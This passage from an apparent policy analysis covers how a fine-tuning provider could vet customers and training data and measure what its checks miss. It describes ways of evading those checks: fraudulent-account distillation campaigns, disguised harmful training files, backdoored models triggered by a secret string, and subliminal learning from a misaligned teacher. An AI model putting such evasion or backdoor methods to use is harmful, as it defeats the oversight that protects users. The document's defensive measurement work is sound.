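A fine-tuning provider should find accounts easier to control than a social platform does, because its customers pay and are often registered businesses. The best evidence on how well identity checks work comes from advertising. In December 2025, Reuters described internal Meta documents on advertiser verification in an article reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta found in tests that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29% when it verified all advertisers in Taiwan and Singapore, which had made verification compulsory. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers had produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones.

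Taiwan's government reported a much larger effect, a 96% fall in investment-scam advertisements. But it had also introduced fines, a public reporting portal and its own scanning system, so verification may not account for the whole fall. According to Meta's documents, some of the blocked advertisements ran in other countries instead. The company now verifies advertisers more widely. Meta (2026) says it wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%.

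Cost had been one reason for Meta's reluctance. A verification company quoted at least $20 per advertiser, which is a large total for a platform with millions of them. For a fine-tuning provider, $20 would be about a sixth of the $120 price of an average job, and most customers would need only one check.

OpenAI already verifies some of its customers. Its *API Organization Verification* describes business checks, which can include official registration or tax records, and identity checks based on a government document. One person can verify only one account or organisation, so a person who loses access cannot simply verify another. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is now closed to first-time customers, so a banned customer cannot return to it by creating a new organisation.

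Identity checks also exclude some honest people. On OpenAI's forum, ryanlldridge described failing the check after submitting a picture of an identity document on a screen instead of the document itself, then being unable to try again. OpenAI says staff can't override the results. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a contact form to anyone who uses them up, since many failures come from blurry photographs or expired documents. A failed photograph is weak evidence of a customer's intentions, so Anthropic's approach suits fine-tuning better.

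Payment and identity checks are still weak against a well-funded evader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Resellers provided much of this access and replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

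Anthropic traced the campaigns through shared payment methods, synchronised activity, network addresses and other metadata. Many of the requests looked ordinary individually, like the examples in a training file with no visibly harmful lines. Anthropic has since shared technical indicators with other AI companies and tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Evaders used these routes most often, but students and safety researchers also depend on them.

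A fine-tuning provider could link accounts in the same way, and could also look for overlapping training files. But a link alone doesn't prove misconduct. A consultancy that trains models for 20 clients may use the same payment card and similar instructions for all of them. The provider should ask who supplied the data before it treats the accounts as a network.

### How revenue can shape enforcement

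A company that knows who its customers are may still hesitate to ban them. According to Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on in November 2025, the company banned advertisers it suspected of fraud only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged the other suspected advertisers more for ads to discourage them.

The threshold formula given earlier makes 95% the right level only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudulent one. That may be true when the advertiser is a small business that depends on its ads, but it is hard to defend if each fraudster cheats many people.

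According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in the first half of 2025 was not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large ones received more than 500 strikes. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

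Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said that in tests, the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's revenue, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The Media Leader later reported that a Meta representative estimated that real scams might have made up 3–4% of the company's 2024 revenue.

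In the quoted replies, Stone disputes the size of the problem and the role of the revenue figure, but not the 95% threshold. A high threshold could reflect only concern for honest advertisers. The revenue figure, though a projection, is stronger evidence that money influenced enforcement, because in the note the manager counted losses from scam advertisements alongside losses from legitimate ones.

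Meta's experience in China shows that sustained effort can reduce banned advertising. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut banned advertisements' share of the company's Chinese advertising revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary.

A fine-tuning provider should suspend every customer after the same number of confirmed violations and keep sales staff out of suspension decisions. It also shouldn't charge suspicious customers more, because it would then earn more from the jobs it has most reason to refuse.

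### Warnings before suspension

Many people who break a rule stop after a warning. In an experiment published in 2021, Mustafa Mikdat Yildirim and colleagues warned Twitter users that they could lose their accounts for using hateful language. Warned users cut their use of such language by about 10% over the following week, and politely worded warnings worked better. Meta said in 2023 that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again within 60 days, though many might have stopped anyway. Neither result concerns determined evaders, who are less likely to care about losing an account.

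OpenAI publishes a scale of penalties for organisations that use GPT-5 through its API. Classifiers rate the risk of each request. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Customers can also attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so one blocked by mistake stays blocked.

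A fine-tuning service would have to adapt this scale. Seven days is long enough for a business to find and stop one user who sends dangerous requests, but a customer who trains one model a month might not submit another file in that time. The provider should therefore count confirmed violations rather than days. It could also assign separate identifiers to a consultancy's clients or a large company's teams, so that one client's misconduct doesn't stop everyone's work.

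Most resubmissions probably come from honest customers. In the earlier example with clustered errors, software refuses about 125 of 10,000 jobs, and ten of the refused jobs are harmful. If the customers behind all ten resubmit, along with half of the other 115, about 85% of those who resubmit are honest. Resubmitting is therefore a poor reason to penalise anyone. A reviewer can learn more by comparing the versions, since a customer fixing a mistake removes the harmful material, while an evader keeps it and changes how it looks.

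| Event | Provider's response | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal | Explain it and let the customer correct the file | A short delay |
| Second refusal of a related file | Keep flags on unchanged lines and offer a review | Another delay, and nothing to gain from submitting the same data again |
| Third refusal within a week | Pause jobs on that data until a person has compared the versions | Up to a few working days |
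| Reviewer confirms an attempt to disguise harmful material | Send a warning and audit every later job before releasing the model | Slower jobs until an appeal succeeds, if the reviewer is wrong |
| Reviewer confirms another attempt after the warning | End access to fine-tuning but keep other services running, unless the misuse is severe | Potentially serious, so a second reviewer should agree |

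A verified match with illegal images should bypass these steps.

### Can a refused customer go elsewhere?

One objection to vetting is that a refused customer can fine-tune an open-weight model instead, without anyone checking the data. Studies of banned online communities give some idea of how many people move elsewhere when they lose access to a service.

Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in 2017 that many members of those communities stopped using the site, and that those who stayed cut their hate speech by at least 80%. In 2021 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two other Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but members of the one that supported Donald Trump showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation after the move.

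Moving is easier when a close substitute already exists. After the social network Parler went offline in January 2021, its users became more active on other fringe platforms. A 2023 study, also led by Horta Ribeiro, found that their total activity on fringe platforms did not fall.

Fine-tuning probably resembles the Parler case more than the Reddit ones. A banned community loses much of its audience when it moves, but someone who wants a harmful model for private use doesn't need an audience. The substitutes are also good. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones and well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI's customers can still fine-tune. Services such as Tinker let customers fine-tune without buying hardware, though they have their own rules. Some customers can even keep the same model, because Microsoft still fine-tunes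 GPT-4o for existing customers, as davevoutila announced.

Screening therefore can't keep a determined person from getting a harmful model for long. It can still stop a provider from building and hosting one, and it deters people who would make only a small effort. It also helps businesses that would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident. These businesses have no reason to take their data elsewhere, because the check protects their users.

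The objection is weakest when a provider offers fine-tuning of a model that is much more capable than any with open weights. An evader who is refused can't get an equivalent elsewhere, at least for some months, so strict identity checks and thorough audits are easier to justify. If open-weight models have already overtaken the provider's model, the same measures would burden honest customers just as much and prevent far less harm.

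## How can a provider measure what gets through?

Whether a check justifies the burden on honest customers depends on how much harm it prevents, and a provider can't measure that by counting the jobs it blocks. Imagine two providers that each block 60 harmful jobs in a month. One has also accepted 5 harmful jobs, and the other has accepted 500. The first provider's recall, the share of harmful jobs it blocked, is 92%, and the second's is 11%.

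Platforms learned not to rely on figures that cover only the content they removed. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained, but conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Somebody has to look at material that passed to find what the systems missed.

### Sampling what people see

Platforms look for misses by drawing a random sample of views and having reviewers label what people saw. The result is the prevalence of violating material:

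prevalence = views of violating items ÷ views of all items

Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view. The figure includes posts that the company removed too late, that a reviewer wrongly left up, or that nobody noticed.

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample contains few of them. YouTube gets more information from each check by grouping views by a classifier's risk score and sampling each group separately. Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to assess the method. His report, *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), uses the example of a hypothetical day with 4,000 checks, on which 0.2% of views were actually violations. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views and got 52.5% of the checks, while the highest-risk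 group had 1% of the views and got 6.4% of the checks.

To correct for the uneven sampling, YouTube weights each group's result by its share of all views. The estimate in Barnett's example is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 checks to be as precise.

YouTube estimated the rate at 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021, give or take 0.01 percentage points. In the conclusion, Barnett gives the rate as about 0.01%, apparently mistaking the margin of error for the estimate.

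Pinterest also uses risk scores to choose its sample, but a language model labels most of the items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system samples items in proportion to views times risk score. It divides each result by the item's chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

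A provider that copies this method shouldn't weight its sample too heavily toward high-scoring items. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in a simulation, the margin of error was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The sample contained many violations, but a few low-scoring items with very small chances of selection dominated the estimate whenever they were sampled.

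### How Meta measures wrongful removals

Prevalence covers what a platform missed. To measure wrongful removals, Meta has people label a sample of removed items and calculates precision, the share that broke the rules. According to Meta's *Precision*, two people may label the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement. Meta reports the result as a 95% range to account for sampling error.

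Extra labellers help. At Pinterest, the majority view of three human reviewers had precision and recall about three percentage points higher than a single reviewer's.

Meta's mistaken removals are a small share of all posts but a much larger share of removals. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so nearly one removal in ten was wrong. Both figures can be accurate because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

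Either case can affect many people. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that, by Meta's count, the company made more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

A fine-tuning provider could make its own record look good or bad in the same way. Suppose it receives 10,200 jobs and blocks 200, of which 60 are harmful and 140 acceptable. It could report that it wrongly blocked 1.4% of jobs, or that 70% of its blocks were wrong. A provider should publish both figures, because the first is more relevant to a customer deciding whether to use the service, and the second to a customer whose job it has just blocked.

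A provider also has to measure precision separately for each kind of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so overall precision mostly reflects precision on spam. Meta therefore estimates the number of mistakes in each area and adds them up.

A provider's precision could differ sharply between types of content. Suppose 100 blocks for matches with known illegal images are 99% correct and 100 blocks for violent text are 20% correct. Overall precision is then about 60%, and anyone who applied that figure to the violent text would expect 40 wrongful blocks instead of the actual 80.

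### Changes in the way people label

A measured rate can change even when nothing on the platform has changed, as Meta's figures for nudity did after changes to reviewer training in 2025.

A more recent fall is also hard to interpret. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook dropped from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to measure prevalence in its next reports, so the new method could account for part of the fall.

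Rules change too. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that YouTube's rate will rise if its guidelines expand to cover a new type of content.

A provider can distinguish changes in labelling from changes in the jobs themselves by keeping a fixed set of past jobs and having reviewers relabel it after every change in the rules, training or tools. If the share labelled harmful rises from 4% to 6%, the labelling has changed, since the jobs are the same. The provider can then publish one period's results under both the old and new methods, so readers can compare that period with the ones before and after.

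### An audit of accepted jobs

The provider in the earlier example accepted 10,000 of its 10,200 jobs. To estimate how many of the accepted jobs are harmful, it can group them by risk score and check a random sample from each group. In this illustration, 500 jobs have high scores just below the blocking threshold, and the other 9,500 have low scores.

| Group | Accepted jobs | Jobs checked | Harmful jobs found | Estimated harmful jobs in the group |
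|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High scores | 500 | 250 | 10 | 20 |
| Low scores | 9,500 | 475 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 725 | 11 | 40 |

Each estimate is the number of jobs in the group multiplied by the share of checked jobs that were harmful. This gives 500 × 10/250 = 20 for the high scores and 9,500 × 1/475 = 20 for the low scores. The provider has accepted about 40 harmful jobs, or 0.4% of the total. It blocked 60, so its recall is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%.

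If the provider had audited only the high-scoring jobs, it would have estimated 20 misses instead of 40 and overestimated its recall at 75%. Low-scoring jobs are rarely harmful, but there are so many of them that they account for half the misses.

The low-scoring group is also the main source of uncertainty, because its estimate rests on one harmful job found among the 475 checked. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with anywhere from 1 to about 110 harmful jobs in the whole group. Even if the estimate for the high-scoring group were correct, recall could be anywhere from 32% to 74%. Checking four times as many low-scoring jobs would roughly halve the uncertainty. At the current sample size, a rise from 40 estimated misses to 80 between audits could easily be chance.

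More checks on high-scoring jobs would improve the estimate little, though they would find more harmful models to withdraw. Barnett makes a related point about YouTube, that sampling measures the size of the problem but can't identify the violations outside the sample. After this audit, the provider can withdraw the 11 models it found, but about 29 others are probably still running.

The audit would also be expensive. At two hours per job, 725 checks would take 1,450 hours, or about nine full-time reviewers for a month. At $100 an hour, the audit would cost $14.50 per accepted job, about an eighth of the average price. A provider could spread the work over a longer period or have auditing agents do most of it.

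Random checks are also harder to justify on privacy grounds than reviews of flagged jobs, because most of the customers have given no cause for suspicion. Asking for consent would make the estimate too low, since customers with something to hide would be more likely to refuse. The provider could instead test every selected model without anyone reading the training file, and ask to see the data only if the model fails the test. The contract should mention random audits from the start.

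Even a thorough check can miss a harmful job, such as one whose model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret string. The audit therefore estimates how many accepted jobs are detectably harmful, and the true number of harmful jobs may be higher.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no harmful jobs doesn't prove there are none, but it does limit how common they can be. If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

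upper bound at 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks

If a provider checks 3,000 jobs and finds none harmful, the share of harmful jobs is probably below 0.1%. With only 100 checks, the same result puts the share below about 3%.

The rule holds only if the auditor recognises every harmful job it checks. If it recognises 56.2% of them, as the auditing agent did in its best single-agent test at a 1% false positive rate, then 3,000 checks that find nothing give a bound of about 0.18%.

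A check may also be unable to raise an alarm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate meant to catch faulty conversations flagged none of 100, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke one of a few fixed rules. An AI judge also assessed quality, but the developers had never connected its findings to the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 125. A provider that sees no flags for a month should therefore submit a file it knows to be harmful before treating the lack of flags as good news.

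### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

At two hours each, 3,000 checks would take people 6,000 hours, so a provider will probably want AI to do most of its auditing. It then has to allow for the AI's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

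Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The provider estimates both by running the auditor on jobs that people have labelled.

The auditing agent has a sensitivity of 56.2% and a specificity of 99%. If it flags 1.2% of accepted jobs, the formula gives a harmful share of (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.562 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.36%. That is about 36 harmful jobs in every 10,000. The agent would flag 120 of those 10,000 jobs, and about 100 of the flags would be false alarms. The other 20 would be a little over half of the harmful jobs.

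This result depends heavily on the false positive rate. The corrected share would be about 1.3% if that rate were 0.5% instead of 1%, and zero if it were 1.2%. The rate Egler and colleagues measured is uncertain by far more than 0.2 percentage points. Measuring a rate of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 6,100 audits of jobs known to be acceptable, and even then the corrected share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

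*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) ran into the same difficulty when using AI to search police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy. According to the study, when about one record in 1,000 is a true case, false positives outnumber true cases unless the classifier's specificity is nearly perfect, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The study therefore applied the correction only to records that an earlier search had picked out, about 78% of which were true cases. A fine-tuning provider could likewise apply the correction to its high-scoring jobs, where harmful ones are more common, but would need another method for the rest.

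*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is with a weak auditor. With a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 95%, the denominator is 0.05, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by 20.

The formula also gives an impossible result when the auditor flags nothing. With the agent's error rates, an observed rate of zero gives a corrected share of −1.8%. Either the sample was too small to include the expected false alarms or the assumed error rates are wrong for these jobs.

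Having people review the agent's flags avoids most of this trouble. Reviewing 120 flags takes 240 hours. If the reviewers confirm 20, the provider can ignore the false positive rate and divide 20 by the sensitivity of 0.562, which again gives about 36 harmful jobs. The provider still has to rely on that sensitivity, which Egler and colleagues measured on eight known attacks.

### Comparing two detectors

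A provider can also estimate its misses by comparing two detectors that work in different ways. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. The formula is:

total ≈ (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose reviewers confirm 40 harmful jobs found by detector A and 30 found by detector B, with 12 in common. A found 12 of B's 30, or 40%, so its own 40 are probably about 40% of all harmful jobs, which puts the total at about 100. Together the detectors found 58 different jobs, so both missed about 42. Chance alone could move the estimate of 100 by about 30 in either direction.

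The calculation works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to find a job that B has found than one that B has missed. In practice, some harmful jobs are easy for any detector to spot, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 20 cases in common instead of 12, the formula would give a total of only 60.

The estimate leaves out harm that neither detector can catch. Suppose another 50 customers had trained models on number sequences from a misaligned teacher model, and both detectors always missed this kind of subliminal learning. The estimate would still be 100, when the true total was 150. A provider should therefore pair detectors that use different evidence, such as a classifier that reads the training file and a test that compares the model's answers before and after training. Even then, it should treat the result as a likely minimum.

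### Planted test jobs

A provider can measure recall more directly by planting jobs. Its testers submit files that they know will produce harmful models and count how many the system stops, so nobody has to search thousands of accepted jobs for misses.

If the system stops 45 of 50 planted jobs, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The testers should use ordinary-looking accounts, and reviewers shouldn't know which jobs are tests. The provider must keep the resulting models away from customers and delete them afterwards. It can't plant illegal images, so it has to test image matching with harmless files whose fingerprints it adds to the match list.

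A planted test's result applies only to the harms the testers thought of. The evaluation by Egler and colleagues was a planted test, so its 56.2% detection rate is an average over eight attacks. A different mix of attacks would have given a different average, even with the same agent, and the agent might catch a ninth method every time or never.

Random audits are more likely than planted tests to turn up something unexpected, because they examine data that real customers chose to submit. A provider can use what it finds to write new planted tests. It should also keep some of the old ones, so that it notices when an update stops the system from catching them.

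A provider can also plant harmless jobs. Resubmitting a small set of acceptable files every day would quickly expose a fault in the safety test like the one a customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*.

Outsiders can run tests as well. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports. This tested a complaints channel rather than a filter, but it produced a figure OpenAI hadn't published. Similar tests of fine-tuning would need the provider's permission, since researchers who submitted harmful files without it could lose their accounts.

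### A counterpart of views

A fine-tuned model can do harm only when somebody uses it, so the number of harmful jobs is an incomplete measure, much as the number of violating posts is for a platform. The nearest counterpart of view-weighted prevalence is the share of use that goes to models the provider should not have deployed:

harmful share of use = tokens processed by harmful models ÷ tokens processed by all fine-tuned models

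Providers already count tokens for billing. davevoutila reported that customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service. To estimate the share of use that goes to models that should have failed vetting, a provider could pick random requests and audit the models that handled them. A model with a million requests a day would be 10,000 times as likely to be picked as one with 100.

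Weighting by use can greatly change the result. For example, one of the 40 missed jobs in the earlier audit might have produced a popular customer service model that handles 2% of all tokens, while the other 39 models together handle 0.01%. Harmful models would then be 0.4% of all models but handle about 2% of tokens. Fixing the popular model would cut their share of tokens to 0.01% but barely change their share of jobs.

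But the measure tracks harm less closely than views do. A violating post can do harm every time someone sees it, whereas a model with weakened refusals may answer thousands of ordinary questions properly for each harmful answer it gives. The provider could sample the model's answers to estimate how many per million are harmful.

At the other extreme, a malicious customer may need only a handful of answers, which would barely affect the share of use. A provider should therefore publish both the share of jobs and the share of use, and list severe cases separately. It can't calculate the share of use for models whose weights customers have downloaded, but it can report how many downloads it allowed.

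### What providers publish now

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some figures on enforcement, but none of those figures shows how often they wrongly reject fine-tuning jobs, reverse those rejections or miss harmful jobs. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports government requests for user data and 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how the company detects violations and handles appeals but gives no error rates. OpenAI's European report for 2025 doesn't cover fine-tuning.

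Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts, appeals and reversals across its services. Of its 15,079 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, it attributes 12,614 to matches with known images and 2,018 to a classifier for new images. These figures cover only what Anthropic found, so, like any count of blocked files, they don't show how much got through.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) states that providers of intermediary services must report the accuracy of their automated moderation. It is unsettled whether those rules cover a fine-tuning service, and also whether such a service counts as a hosting service.

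The best public figure for misses still comes from a research experiment by Egler and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies can say whether 0.01% or 5% of the fine-tuned models now in use should have been stopped.

### What they should publish

A short annual or half-yearly report would be enough to judge a provider's vetting. It needs five sets of figures:

- the number of jobs submitted, the number refused because of the data, and the number of models withheld after testing
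- the precision of those refusals for each broad category, from a random sample that includes customers who didn't appeal
- the estimated share of accepted jobs that were harmful, and the share of use that went to the resulting models
- the number of appeals and reversals, and how long decisions took
- recall on planted jobs, grouped into a few broad types of attack

Each estimate should come with a 95% range, the number of checks behind it and a note of any change in method. The provider should also publish its auditor's recall, which is the share of actual violations the auditor catches. Otherwise, a company that searches thoroughly for its mistakes will appear worse than one that barely looks, because it will find more of them.

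Reversal rates can't replace the precision sample because they depend on who appeals. If a small provider publishes figures by category every six months, they might reveal individual customers, so it could combine categories or publish once a year instead.

Providers should keep thresholds private, just as they should leave the limit on flags out of refusal messages. Publishing a recall of 60% helps an evader much less, because the evader still doesn't know how to be among the 40% that get through. Detailed results for each attack are closer to thresholds in how much they help. If a provider reported that a particular cipher succeeds nine times in ten, evaders would know to use it, so the provider should fix the weakness before publishing the result.

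Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a threshold is reasonable, or whether the provider relaxed it to keep a large customer. Even Pinterest, which publishes its measuring method in detail, keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so other companies can copy its method but nobody outside can judge its results.

An independent auditor could review the thresholds confidentially and report only whether the published figures are sound. Barnett's review of YouTube is a partial precedent. Barnett read internal documents and questioned staff, but had no access to the underlying data or code and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. An auditor of fine-tuning would also need to recheck a random sample of accepted jobs, because the estimate of misses depends on the accuracy of the labels.
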